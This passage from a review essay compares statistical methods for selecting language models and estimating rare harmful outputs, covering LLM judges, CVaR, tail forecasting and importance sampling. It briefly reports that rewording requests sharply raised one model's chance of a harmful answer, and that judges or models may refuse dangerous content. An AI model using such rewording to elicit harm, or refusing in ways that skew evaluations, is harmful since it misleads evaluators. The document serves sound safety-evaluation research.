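The experiments covered 156 models and 23 datasets, on tasks such as mathematics, translation and summarization. The scores were either right-or-wrong marks or measures of overlap with a reference text, all with a maximum of 1. For each dataset, Durmazkeser and colleagues drew 1,000 random pools of 200 to 1,000 queries and compared Select-LLM with five other ways of choosing queries. On all 23 datasets, Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model in every run. The reduction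 ranged from 14.9% for Russian–English translation to 81.8% for one summarization dataset.

A method can find the best model in most runs and still choose a much worse one in the rest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at the smallest budget where Select-LLM found the best model in 70% of runs, its choice in the worst 5% of runs scored at least 14.4% below the best. With randomly chosen queries and the same budget, the figure was 2.4%. At the budget where Select-LLM reached 90%, the figures were 0.6% for Select-LLM and 2.2% for random queries. Select-LLM's worst runs were probably so poor at first because it picks queries on which the models disagree. These are not typical of the pool, so early averages can mislead.

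A safety evaluator could use the same idea, since one model's severe failure may look different from the other models' answers. But similarity between texts is a poor guide to severity, because a command that deletes one file can differ by a few characters from one that deletes every file.

### Predicting scores without trusting the predictions

Tolochinsky and colleagues, who predict some scores instead of collecting them, used right-or-wrong scores for 4,400 models on 21,500 questions from six benchmarks. They used the older half of the models to train the predictor on which questions models tend to get right or wrong together, and drew the candidates from the newer half. The main tests compared 1,000 candidates, and the best one led by one to three percentage points. The budget covered less than 6% of all pairs of models and questions.

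Each new score yields an estimate of the model's accuracy that combines the real scores so far, the predictions for all other questions, and a correction. The correction is the difference between the new score and its prediction, multiplied by the number of questions that had no score yet. It makes the estimate right on average, however poor the predictions are. For example, if the predictions for a model average 0.9 but its true accuracy is 0.7, the correction averages −0.2 per question. Good predictions make the estimate more precise. With the best possible weight on the predictions, a correlation of 0.7 between predicted and true scores roughly halves the variance.

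Tolochinsky and colleagues also tested a version that skipped the correction and treated the predictions as real scores. It performed worst on both sets of benchmarks, at every gap and every budget, behind even an algorithm that used no predictions. In this experiment with real models, a biased estimate therefore led to worse choices than a noisier unbiased one. Median-of-means and truncated means also accept some bias to reduce random error, but their bias comes from ignoring extreme scores rather than from a predictor, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

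### Queries that arrive one at a time

*Which LLM to pick?* presents a method that decides, as each prompt arrives, whether to request a correct answer. The loss is one minus the similarity between a model's answer and the correct one, so it is also bounded. In tests with ten datasets and more than 130 models, the method needed up to 71.67% fewer annotations than the strongest competing method to find the best model. It did less well when a near-best model was enough. To find one within 2.5% of the best, it needed 28% more annotations than the strongest competing method on a set of calculus problems and 20% more on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset.

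This method can produce very large values from small scores. It annotates a prompt with some probability q and divides the loss by q, so that the total is correct on average. A loss of 0.8 on a prompt that had a 2% chance of annotation counts as 40. *Which LLM to pick?* notes that such weights can make the loss estimates unstable, so it sets a minimum for q. By its formula, with 20 models, 1,000 prompts and a variance of 0.03 between the models' losses, the minimum is about 0.32, so no loss is multiplied by more than about 3.2. The minimum limits extreme values without the bias of truncation, because the method annotates prompts that would otherwise have a lower q more often instead of reducing the weight of their scores.

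An evaluator who samples risky-looking prompts more heavily and reweights the results faces the same problem, because a harmful output on a prompt that was unlikely to be selected can dominate the weighted average even when harm scores only range from 0 to 1. Sampling such rarely selected prompts more often is the safer remedy if the budget allows.

### Wins and losses

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score each one. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, use win-or-loss data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Some models cost much more to run than others, and they aim to identify the best one with a given confidence at the lowest total cost.

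The best model here is the Condorcet winner, the one that beats each of the others more than half the time. One can exist even when the other models have no consistent order. In the data for vision tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash, but an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beat all three.

The algorithm looks for the cheapest way to rule out each losing model, which may mean comparing it with an inexpensive model instead of the expensive leader. On four Chatbot Arena datasets, it cost 2.4% to 5.9% less on average than a version that ignored prices. The two versions' 99.7% confidence intervals overlap on every dataset, so the size of this saving is uncertain.

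Gharat and colleagues set the tolerated error probability, δ, at one in ten billion. Such a strict target is practical because each comparison can only end in a win or a loss. Their lower bound on the sampling needed is proportional to ln(1/(4δ)), so it is only about 13 times as high as it would be for a tolerated error of 5%.

The Condorcet winner can be a very bad choice if severity matters, because a win rate, like a median, does not depend on how large the worst harms are. Suppose model A causes a harm of 1 on every prompt, while model B causes no harm on 99% of prompts and a harm of 1,000 on the rest. B wins 99% of comparisons, but its mean harm is ten times A's.

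### No test of heavy tails

All four studies use bounded scores and judge models by averages or win rates. None of their main experiments includes heavy-tailed scores, median-of-means or truncated means, so the studies provide no direct evidence on whether robust estimators lead to better choices between real models.

There is little reason to expect median-of-means to improve on the sample mean for these scores, because none of them are extreme. In large samples it needs 57% more data than the sample mean, which would shrink the largest reduction in model calls that Tolochinsky and colleagues achieved from 46% to about 15%.

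### When the judge makes the mistake

Robust estimators have a clearer use in combining several judgments of the same output. Many evaluators now have language models score outputs, and some average the scores of a panel of such judges. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine learning conference, replaced that average with a robust aggregate. They consider four kinds of failure:

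- The software cannot read a judge's answer and records zero for every attribute.
- A judge gives scores near the maximum whatever the quality.
- A judge confuses the attributes, so that each score looks plausible but the combination does not.
- A judge returns numbers far outside the scale.

Naturally occurring unreadable answers made up an average of 0.59% of scores on the HelpSteer 2 benchmark and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3, whose samples were multilingual. For the smallest judge, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the rate on HelpSteer 3 was 33%.

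Acharya and colleagues combine the judges' ratings using the geometric median. Each judge rates up to five attributes, such as helpfulness, and these ratings form a point. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. If three judges rate a single attribute, it is the middle score. The paper uses a known result that limits how far a bad judge can move it. If two of three judges' points lie within r of the truth, the geometric median lies within about 1.15r, wherever the third point is. Median-of-means would add nothing on such a small panel, because with one judge per block it is the same estimator.

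In the experiments, committees of three judges scored answers from three benchmarks, and Acharya and colleagues replaced a share of the scores with artificial errors. They measured accuracy by the root mean square difference from the reference scores:

| Artificial errors | Geometric median compared with the average |
|---|---|
| None | error up to 6.4% larger, typically 0.9% larger |
| Zeros, or scores reversed on the scale | difference of about 0.3 points at most |
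| Each attribute set at random to the minimum or maximum, in 30% of cases | 1.18 instead of about 1.45 for one committee |
| Values far above the scale, in 40% of cases | about 9 instead of about 5,000 on HelpSteer 2 |

The largest gain is the least relevant in practice, because a range check would catch a score of 5,000 on a scale from 0 to 4. Once all scores are within the scale, one bad judge out of three can move the average by at most a third of the scale's width. The two methods differed little on zeros, the only failure whose natural rate the paper reports. Software can also detect an unreadable answer and ask the judge again, which is better than recording a zero and relying on the aggregation method to limit its effect.

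Recording unreadable answers as zeros is dangerous for harm scores, because zero means harmless. If judges failed independently 3.38% of the time, at least two of three would fail on about one output in 300, and the median score would then be zero. At a failure rate of 33%, this would happen on about one output in four. But judges may fail together, for example by refusing to discuss the most dangerous outputs. A panel could then record most of the severe harms as zero, and no aggregate of its scores could recover them.

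Robustly combining the judges' scores for each output keeps a model's rare harmful outputs in its average when the judges agree on them. If all three judges correctly score one output in 1,000 as a harm of 10, the geometric median for that output is 10, whereas median-of-means across the outputs would discard that harm. A panel also helps to distinguish mistaken extreme scores from real ones, because a judge that disagrees with two others about the same output is probably wrong.

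The majority of judges can still be wrong. If only one of three notices a subtle but severe harm, the middle score is zero, whereas the average would keep a third of that judge's score. Acharya and colleagues also tested only how accurate the combined scores were, not whether they led to better choices between models. More accurate scores do not necessarily improve those choices, because an error that affects all candidates equally does not change their order.

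### Eleven models compared by mean and by tail

In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) come closest to the evaluator's problem because they scored harm and compared both the mean and the tail. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, all now superseded. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated each answer for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information.

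Abhishek and colleagues combine the three judges' ratings with a formula that gives more weight to the most severe rating. If one judge gives 1 and the other two give 0, the result is 0.78, compared with 0.33 for the average and 0 for the median. The formula is more likely than the median to keep a harm that only one judge noticed, but also to keep one judge's false alarm.

The result is a score h between 0 and 1 for each of the four kinds of harm. The next step turns each score into

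−ln(1 − h + 0.000001)

and adds up the four values. The table gives each model's mean of this total and its CVaR, the mean over the worst 5% of prompts. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total harm from the worst 5% | Mean without the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 54% | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 42% | 0.27 |
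| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 38% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 35% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 33% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 30% | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.209 | 5.29 | 22% | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 22% | 1.06 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 23% | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 20% | 1.65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 19% | 1.83 |

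Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide severe failures and report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails. The table gives little support for this. Mean and CVaR rank the models identically except for one adjacent pair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Among models whose means are within 10% of each other, the CVaRs differ by at most 13%. The paper's example of a "decision flip" is GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat, but they rank seventh and eighth by both measures.

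The last column is a kind of trimmed mean, and it ranks all 11 models in the same order as the plain mean. The models that do worse on ordinary prompts also do worse on the worst ones, so ignoring the tail doesn't change the ranking. Neither the plain mean nor this amount of trimming would have led to a wrong choice on these data, so a robust estimator would have had nothing to correct.

### Where the long tail comes from

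The harm in this comparison is quite concentrated. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst 5% of prompts account for 54% of the total, compared with 37% for a Pareto score with a tail index of 1.5. But the Pareto score has no upper limit, and the judges' ratings do. Much of the long tail comes from the logarithm:

| Score h | Value after the transform |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
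| 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 13.8 |

Under the transform, a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as a rise from 0 to 0.9, though AI judges probably cannot reliably distinguish 0.99 from 0.999. The maximum of 13.8 depends only on the small constant in the formula, and a constant of one in a billion would raise it to 20.7. Before the transform, a combined score that also runs from 0 to 1 has a CVaR between 0.77 and 0.998 for all 11 models.

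The constant can also affect the ranking by mean. An answer that receives the maximum for one kind of harm from all three judges adds 13.8 to the model's total, or 0.015 to its mean over 901 prompts. This is more than the 0.014 difference between the means of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Abhishek and colleagues describe their scores as suited to comparing models, not as calibrated measures of real harm. But comparisons by mean or CVaR also depend on the spacing between scores, so a different transform could change the order of close models.

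### Models that the data cannot separate

Abhishek and colleagues measured the uncertainty with the bootstrap. They drew 901 prompts at random from the original 901, with replacement, recomputed every model's CVaR on the same draw, and repeated this 10,000 times. For 44 of the 55 pairs of models, the 95% interval for the difference in CVaR excluded zero. The other 11 pairs were too close to separate, including the two Llama models, which differ by 0.46 with an interval from −1.4 to 2.4.

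CVaR is harder to estimate than the mean because it depends on only about 45 of the 901 prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval is about ±20% for the CVaR but only ±7% for the mean. The two measures rank only one pair of models differently. The means of that pair differ by 0.014, and each has a margin of error of about 0.06, so their order could easily be due to chance.

The choice of judges affected the ranking more than the choice between mean and CVaR. Switching from CVaR to the mean changed the order of one pair of models. Dropping Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge changed the order of three pairs in the CVaR ranking, but dropping GPT-5.1 changed none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the 11 candidates, which could bias the scores, although the judges did not know which model had written each answer.

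The bootstrap intervals account only for the choice of prompts. Each model answered each prompt once, so the intervals leave out variation between repeated answers. They also don't account for harms that none of the 901 prompts provoked. A model may also have scored well by refusing to answer, as Abhishek and colleagues point out.

### Plain averages on bounded scores

These experiments give an evaluator with bounded scores no reason to replace the plain average across outputs. The savings in the selection studies came from choosing better queries and from unbiased use of predictions. Trimming the tail did not change the order of the models in the SHARP data. Robust aggregation helped when it corrected artificial errors by judges, and an evaluator can use it for that and still average the resulting scores over all outputs.

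A bounded scale has the same drawback as a capped mean. On a scale from 1 to 10, the worst possible output counts at most ten times as much as the mildest one, even if it does a million times as much harm, and no estimator can recover that difference from the scores.

Researchers could adapt the selection studies to test the estimators on unbounded losses. They could collect a large pool of outputs, estimate the loss in dollars for each, and treat each model's average over the pool as its true mean. They could then draw thousands of small samples and count how often the plain average, median-of-means and a truncated mean each pick the wrong model. The pool would have to be large enough to contain the rare severe losses, which may occur in far fewer than one in 901 prompts.

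## Measurements of rare failures in language models

A robust estimator changes how an evaluator averages a sample, but it can't account for failures missing from the sample. If 1,000 outputs are all harmless, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on the rate of harm, which still allows three million harmful outputs in a billion uses. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent at that scale. Several recent studies therefore try to measure how often such failures occur.

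### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same query harmlessly 9,999 times and harmfully once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces a given harmful output the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test draws one output per query and records whether it is harmful. The elicitation probability also shows how likely each query was to produce the harmful output, even if every output in the test was harmless.

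Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation to forecast the highest one among many more queries. They call this the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the evaluation.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p but has no upper limit.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, note the share S of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, S is about 0.1% for the highest score and 1% for the tenth.
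4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the highest probability among n queries, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The largest of many independent values often approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls exponentially, so ln S falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason why elicitation scores should behave this way, and rely mainly on their tests.

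Suppose an evaluator measures 1,000 queries, and the line passes through an elicitation probability of one in a million at S = 1% and one in 10,000 at S = 0.1%. Each tenfold step in rarity then divides −ln p by 1.5:

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability on the line |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
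| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 |

If the line is right, about 90% of the model's average rate of harm comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. The average elicitation probability in a sample of 1,000 queries is then typically about a fifth of the true rate, even if the evaluator measures each query's probability exactly. Median-of-means and truncation would both lower this estimate further.

### How accurate the forecasts were

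For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. They measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a developer can compute from the model's word probabilities without sampling any outputs. They then used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now superseded.

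They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the top ten. The table converts their average errors, which they measured on a logarithmic scale, into factors:

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 47 | 230 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, with one output per query | 19 | 330 |

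The last quantity is the most useful for comparing mean harm because, when small, it roughly equals the number of queries times the average rate of harm.

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure and the average error of 47 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. Many of these errors were on tiny probabilities, so the forecasts were still within 0.02 of the true probability on average. Increasing the evaluation from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error of forecasts over 10,000 queries from a factor of 140 to a factor of 19.

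In a smaller but more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a keyword that indicated useful harmful information. Their forecasts of the highest probability, for up to 10,000 queries, were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. The probabilities in this test were much higher, which leaves less room for large relative errors.

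Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates can cause false alarms or lead auditors to look in the wrong place. In their main test, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the bell curve did so 72% of the time.

### Queries that the evaluation lacks

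Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source and did not test the effect of a change in what users ask. Even with a single source, a small evaluation can miss an entire type of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts flagged as toxic and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

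They trace the errors to several causes. One is chance variation in the top scores, which has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. The others depend on the model. If a model's tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the evaluation lacks a rare, risky kind of query, the forecast tends to be too low. The model-dependent errors matter more to an evaluator choosing between models, because they can change the models' ranking.

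Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. A developer could use the method before release, but it is unavailable to an evaluator comparing finished models.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

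The forecasts need an elicitation probability for every query, and measuring a small one by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw outputs from a modified version of the model that fails more often, then reweight each output to correct for the modification. For k outputs x₁, …, xₖ, the estimate is

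(1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model produces x, and q(x) is the probability that the modified model does.

Suppose the original model responds harmfully to a query one time in 10,000 and the modified one does so one time in five. If every harmful output is 2,000 times as likely under the modified model, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 500 outputs from the modified model contains about 100 harmful ones, so the estimated rate for the original model is 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator drew 500 outputs from the original model instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

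The estimate is right on average for any modified model that can produce every output the original can. But it can be unreliable if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose half of the original's harmful outputs are of a kind that the modified model produces only once in 10,000 outputs. A sample of 500 then has a 95% chance of missing that kind, in which case the estimate is about half the true value. If one such output does appear, it has a weight of 1/2, and the estimate is about ten times too high. One output then dominates the estimate, as a single large harm score can, but here the weights are the cause. Truncating the weights would make the estimate more stable but would also make it undercount harm.

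Stronger modifications produce more harmful outputs but also more uneven weights, so Angell and colleagues choose a modified model that fails often but remains close to the original. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, a much smaller saving than the 2,500-fold reduction that equal weights would give in the example above.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not a modified one, and periodically shift the budget towards partly written outputs that look more likely to end in the failure.

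### The check against brute force

Angell and colleagues tested their method on 313 harmful requests and five small open-weight models. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 reweighted outputs with the share of 10,000 outputs from the original model that were harmful. The two figures agreed closely for most requests.

The check provides little evidence about the rarest failures, though. At a true probability of 0.1%, 10,000 outputs contain about ten harmful ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. At 0.01%, more than a third of samples that size contain no harmful outputs, and the comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no harm. Some reported estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could confirm.

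Errors by the automated judge also limit these measurements. If the judge labels one in 1,000 harmless outputs as harmful, a model that fails on one in 10,000 outputs will appear to fail about 11 times as often. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge labels outputs as harmful, including the false positives.

Small changes in a request's wording had large effects on the probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the probability rose from about one in seven million to one in 700. An evaluator who wants a model's overall failure rate may therefore gain more from adding queries than from measuring a few very precisely.

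The reworded requests were also used to test forecasting. Estimates for 30% of them predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. But the split was random, so most requests had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings, but it gives much less evidence about new kinds of request.

### Estimating how often responses run away

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study a failure in which a model keeps writing far beyond any useful length, which wastes computing time and money. The failure's severity has a natural unit, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they estimate how often a response reaches 20,000 tokens and, separately, how often it becomes almost entirely repetitive. Their method needs only the model's responses, so it also works on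 commercial models whose internals are secret.

They reach the rare event through a series of more common ones. They first collect 1,000 responses to prompts from a fixed distribution and find the length that the longest 10% exceed. They then sample from the part of the prompt distribution that produces responses above that length, find the length that the longest 10% of the new set exceed, and continue until at least 10% reach 20,000 tokens. If the last set of N responses contains r that reach the target, and there were j earlier steps, the estimate is

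0.1ʲ · r/N.

For Qwen3 14B, the first two thresholds were 330 and 562 tokens, and about 39% of the last set of responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability that a response reaches 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.39, or 0.39%, based on 2,800 responses.

At this probability, 2,800 ordinary responses would contain about 11 runaway ones, so the method helps little. It helps more when the event is rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the estimated chance of reaching 6,000 tokens was 0.023%. The method used 3,700 responses, and the same number of ordinary ones would have had a 42% chance of including none that long. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the direct method's 95% confidence interval, but none of these comparisons involved very rare events.

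All ten open-weight models and both frontier models produced runaway responses. On the same prompt distribution, the estimated probability of a runaway response in the open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Changing the prompt distribution changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The prompts are artificial, and Eshra and colleagues stress that the figures do not estimate how often the failure happens in real use.

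### Whether the severity tail is heavy

The thresholds from each step also describe the shape of the tail. The last column below gives the tail index of a power law that would pass through the 10% point and the estimate at 20,000 tokens:

| Model | Length that 10% exceed | Chance of reaching 20,000 tokens | Implied tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 637 | 0.93% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 330 | 0.39% | 0.8 |
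| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 3,706 | 1.3% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 878 | 0.034% | 1.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 2,035 | 0.13% | 1.9 |

All five indices are below 2, so if the power law continued forever, the variance would be infinite, and so would the mean for the first two models. But a power law describes some of these tails poorly. For Nemotron Nano 9B, about 1% of responses exceed 1,267 tokens and 0.93% reach 20,000, so nearly all the responses above 1,267 tokens also reach 20,000. The model seems to produce two kinds of response, ordinary ones of a few hundred tokens and a small share that never end.

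A limit on output length bounds this tail. Unlike the top of a rating scale, it also bounds the actual harm, because the model stops writing. The mean and variance are then finite, but they depend on the limit. When Eshra and colleagues raised the limit to between 32,768 and 100,000 tokens for four models, runaway responses tended to continue until they reached it. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an estimated 16% of responses reached 20,000 tokens and 11.5% reached 100,000. Responses that reach the limit therefore add about 3,200 tokens to the average length when the limit is 20,000, and 11,500 when it is 100,000.

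The limit on response length can determine which model uses fewer tokens on average. Suppose model A always writes 1,000 tokens, while model B writes 500 on 99% of prompts and reaches the limit on the rest. B averages 695 tokens with a limit of 20,000, which is fewer than A, but 1,495 with a limit of 100,000, which is more than A. Median-of-means with 25 blocks of 40 responses would usually estimate B's average at 500 under either limit, because most blocks contain no response that reaches the limit.

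Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, scored 30,000 responses from each of four models with a classifier that returns a probability of toxicity. A standard fit to the highest scores implied tail indices of about 0.8 to 1.1, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. After converting each score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1−s)), Zhou found light tails for all four models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, a small disturbance to one model's inputs appeared to change the tail considerably, but with 30,000 prompts the apparent change was 30 times smaller.

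The result does not show that the underlying harm is light-tailed. If log-odds have an exponential tail, the odds have a power-law tail, so whether the harm is heavy-tailed depends on which scale reflects real damage. The logarithm in SHARP raised the same problem.

### What an evaluator can do with these estimates

The studies mostly estimate probabilities, so an evaluator comparing mean harm still needs estimates of severity. Ranking by failure rate alone can favour the model with the higher mean harm, as in the earlier example with losses of $1 and $100,000.

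Importance sampling can account for severity if h(x) is the loss from an output instead of 0 or 1, and the estimate is still correct on average. Angell and colleagues did not test this version. The average loss would be harder to estimate, because a large loss can coincide with a large weight.

Extrapolating severity beyond the largest observed loss is even riskier. In *On the Impacts of Tail Model Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang and Lam (2019) simulated heavy-tailed data and estimated the probability that a sum of such values would exceed a very high level. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for extreme values, and computed 95% confidence intervals. With a maximum likelihood fit to the top 5% of the data, the intervals contained the true probability in 90% of trials with 10,000 data points but in none with a million, because more data narrowed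 the intervals around a biased estimate. Fitting only the top 0.5% raised coverage at a million points to 97%, but an evaluator with a few thousand scores would have only a handful of values to fit.

All of these methods also need a named failure and a distribution of queries. They can show that a known failure is rarer in one model than in another, but they cannot rule out a failure that nobody has thought to measure, for the reasons behind the impossibility theorems. The choice of failure can also change which model does better. Eshra and colleagues tested two models with two common prompt distributions, and under both, Qwen3.8 27B ran away more often than Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, but Nemotron became repetitive more often.

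None of the three main studies uses its estimates to pick the safest model and then checks whether the choice was right. Eshra and colleagues suggest comparing candidate models by tail risk, but their estimates are noisy. For Qwen3 14B, the estimated chance of reaching 32,768 tokens was almost twice the estimated chance of reaching 20,000, although the true chance cannot be higher.

Angell and colleagues report that the ranking of two models changed with the number of samples per request. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. With 10,000 samples, Llama had produced at least one harmful output for 74% of requests and Qwen for 64%. This measure counts a request that produces a harmful output once in 5,000 samples the same as one that produces it every time. The average probability of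 a harmful output does not depend on the number of samples, so the reversal doesn't show which model has the lower average.

Zhou describes earlier work by Nitsure and colleagues in which ranking models by CVaR gives a different order from ranking them by average win rate. Those rankings use ordinary samples instead of rare-event estimates, and a win rate ignores severity, so the disagreement does not show that CVaR and mean harm would rank the models differently.

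Jones and colleagues come closest to measuring selection error. They used their forecasts to choose which of two models would write the query with the highest elicitation probability for a fixed computing budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

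## What records of real losses show about the tail

The theorems on heavy-tailed selection depend on whether the severity of harm has a finite variance. The rare-failure studies mostly do not measure severity, but insurers, bank regulators and historians have recorded it for other kinds of loss, including data breaches, operational failures at banks and deaths in war.

### Estimating a tail index

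Researchers usually estimate the tail index a from only the largest losses, the k losses x above a chosen threshold u. If those losses follow a Pareto tail, the average of ln(x/u) is 1/a, so the reciprocal of that average estimates a. This is Hill's estimator, and its standard error is about a/√k. With 100 losses above the threshold and an average of 1.25, the estimate is 0.8, with a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 0.96.

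The other common method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over the threshold. Its shape parameter ξ equals 1/a, so the variance is infinite if ξ ≥ 0.5 and the mean is infinite if ξ ≥ 1. Both methods need a threshold, and Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, mention using the top 1% to 5% of the data as a rough guide for choosing it.

### Cyber incidents, banks and wars

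Maillart and Sornette (2008) made an early estimate of the tail for data breaches in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, using 956 events, mostly in the United States, and measuring each by the number of personal records lost. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) found that the tail index for hacking attacks fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015, which means the tail became much heavier.

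The tail index of a breach's cost depends on how cost grows with the number of records lost. Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate that cost grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, and another, which includes larger breaches, with a power of 0.3. If records have tail index a and cost grows as records to the power c, the tail index of cost is a/c. Ignoring the scatter in costs, an index of 0.35 for records becomes about 0.46 or 1.2 for dollars.

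*What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) uses monetary losses directly, and Chen and Wang give the tail index from that study as 0.6 to 0.7. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compares two commercial databases of monetary losses, Advisen and SAS OpRisk, and reports somewhat higher tail indices for most categories.

The standard source for banks is Marco Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of 47,000 losses from operational problems, such as fraud, legal settlements and system failures, at 89 banks. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, report that the tail index was below 1 in six of his eight business lines, but that the difference was statistically significant in only three. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for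 operational risk*, examine what such estimates mean for risk management. One difficulty is that a single loss can ruin the bank.

The longest record is of wars. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected data on 565 conflicts with more than 3,000 deaths each and fitted the tail to the 331 with more than 25,000.

| Losses | Period | Source | Losses in the tail | Tail index (95% interval) |
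|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records per breach | 2000–2008 | Maillart and Sornette | above 70,000 records | 0.7 (reported as ±0.1) |
| Records per hack, US | 2014–2017 | Wheatley and colleagues | 167 | 0.35 (0.29–0.41) |
| Money, malicious cyber incidents, Advisen | since 2001 | Eling and colleagues | 87 | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) |
| Money, negligent cyber incidents, Advisen | since 2001 | Eling and colleagues | 34 | 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
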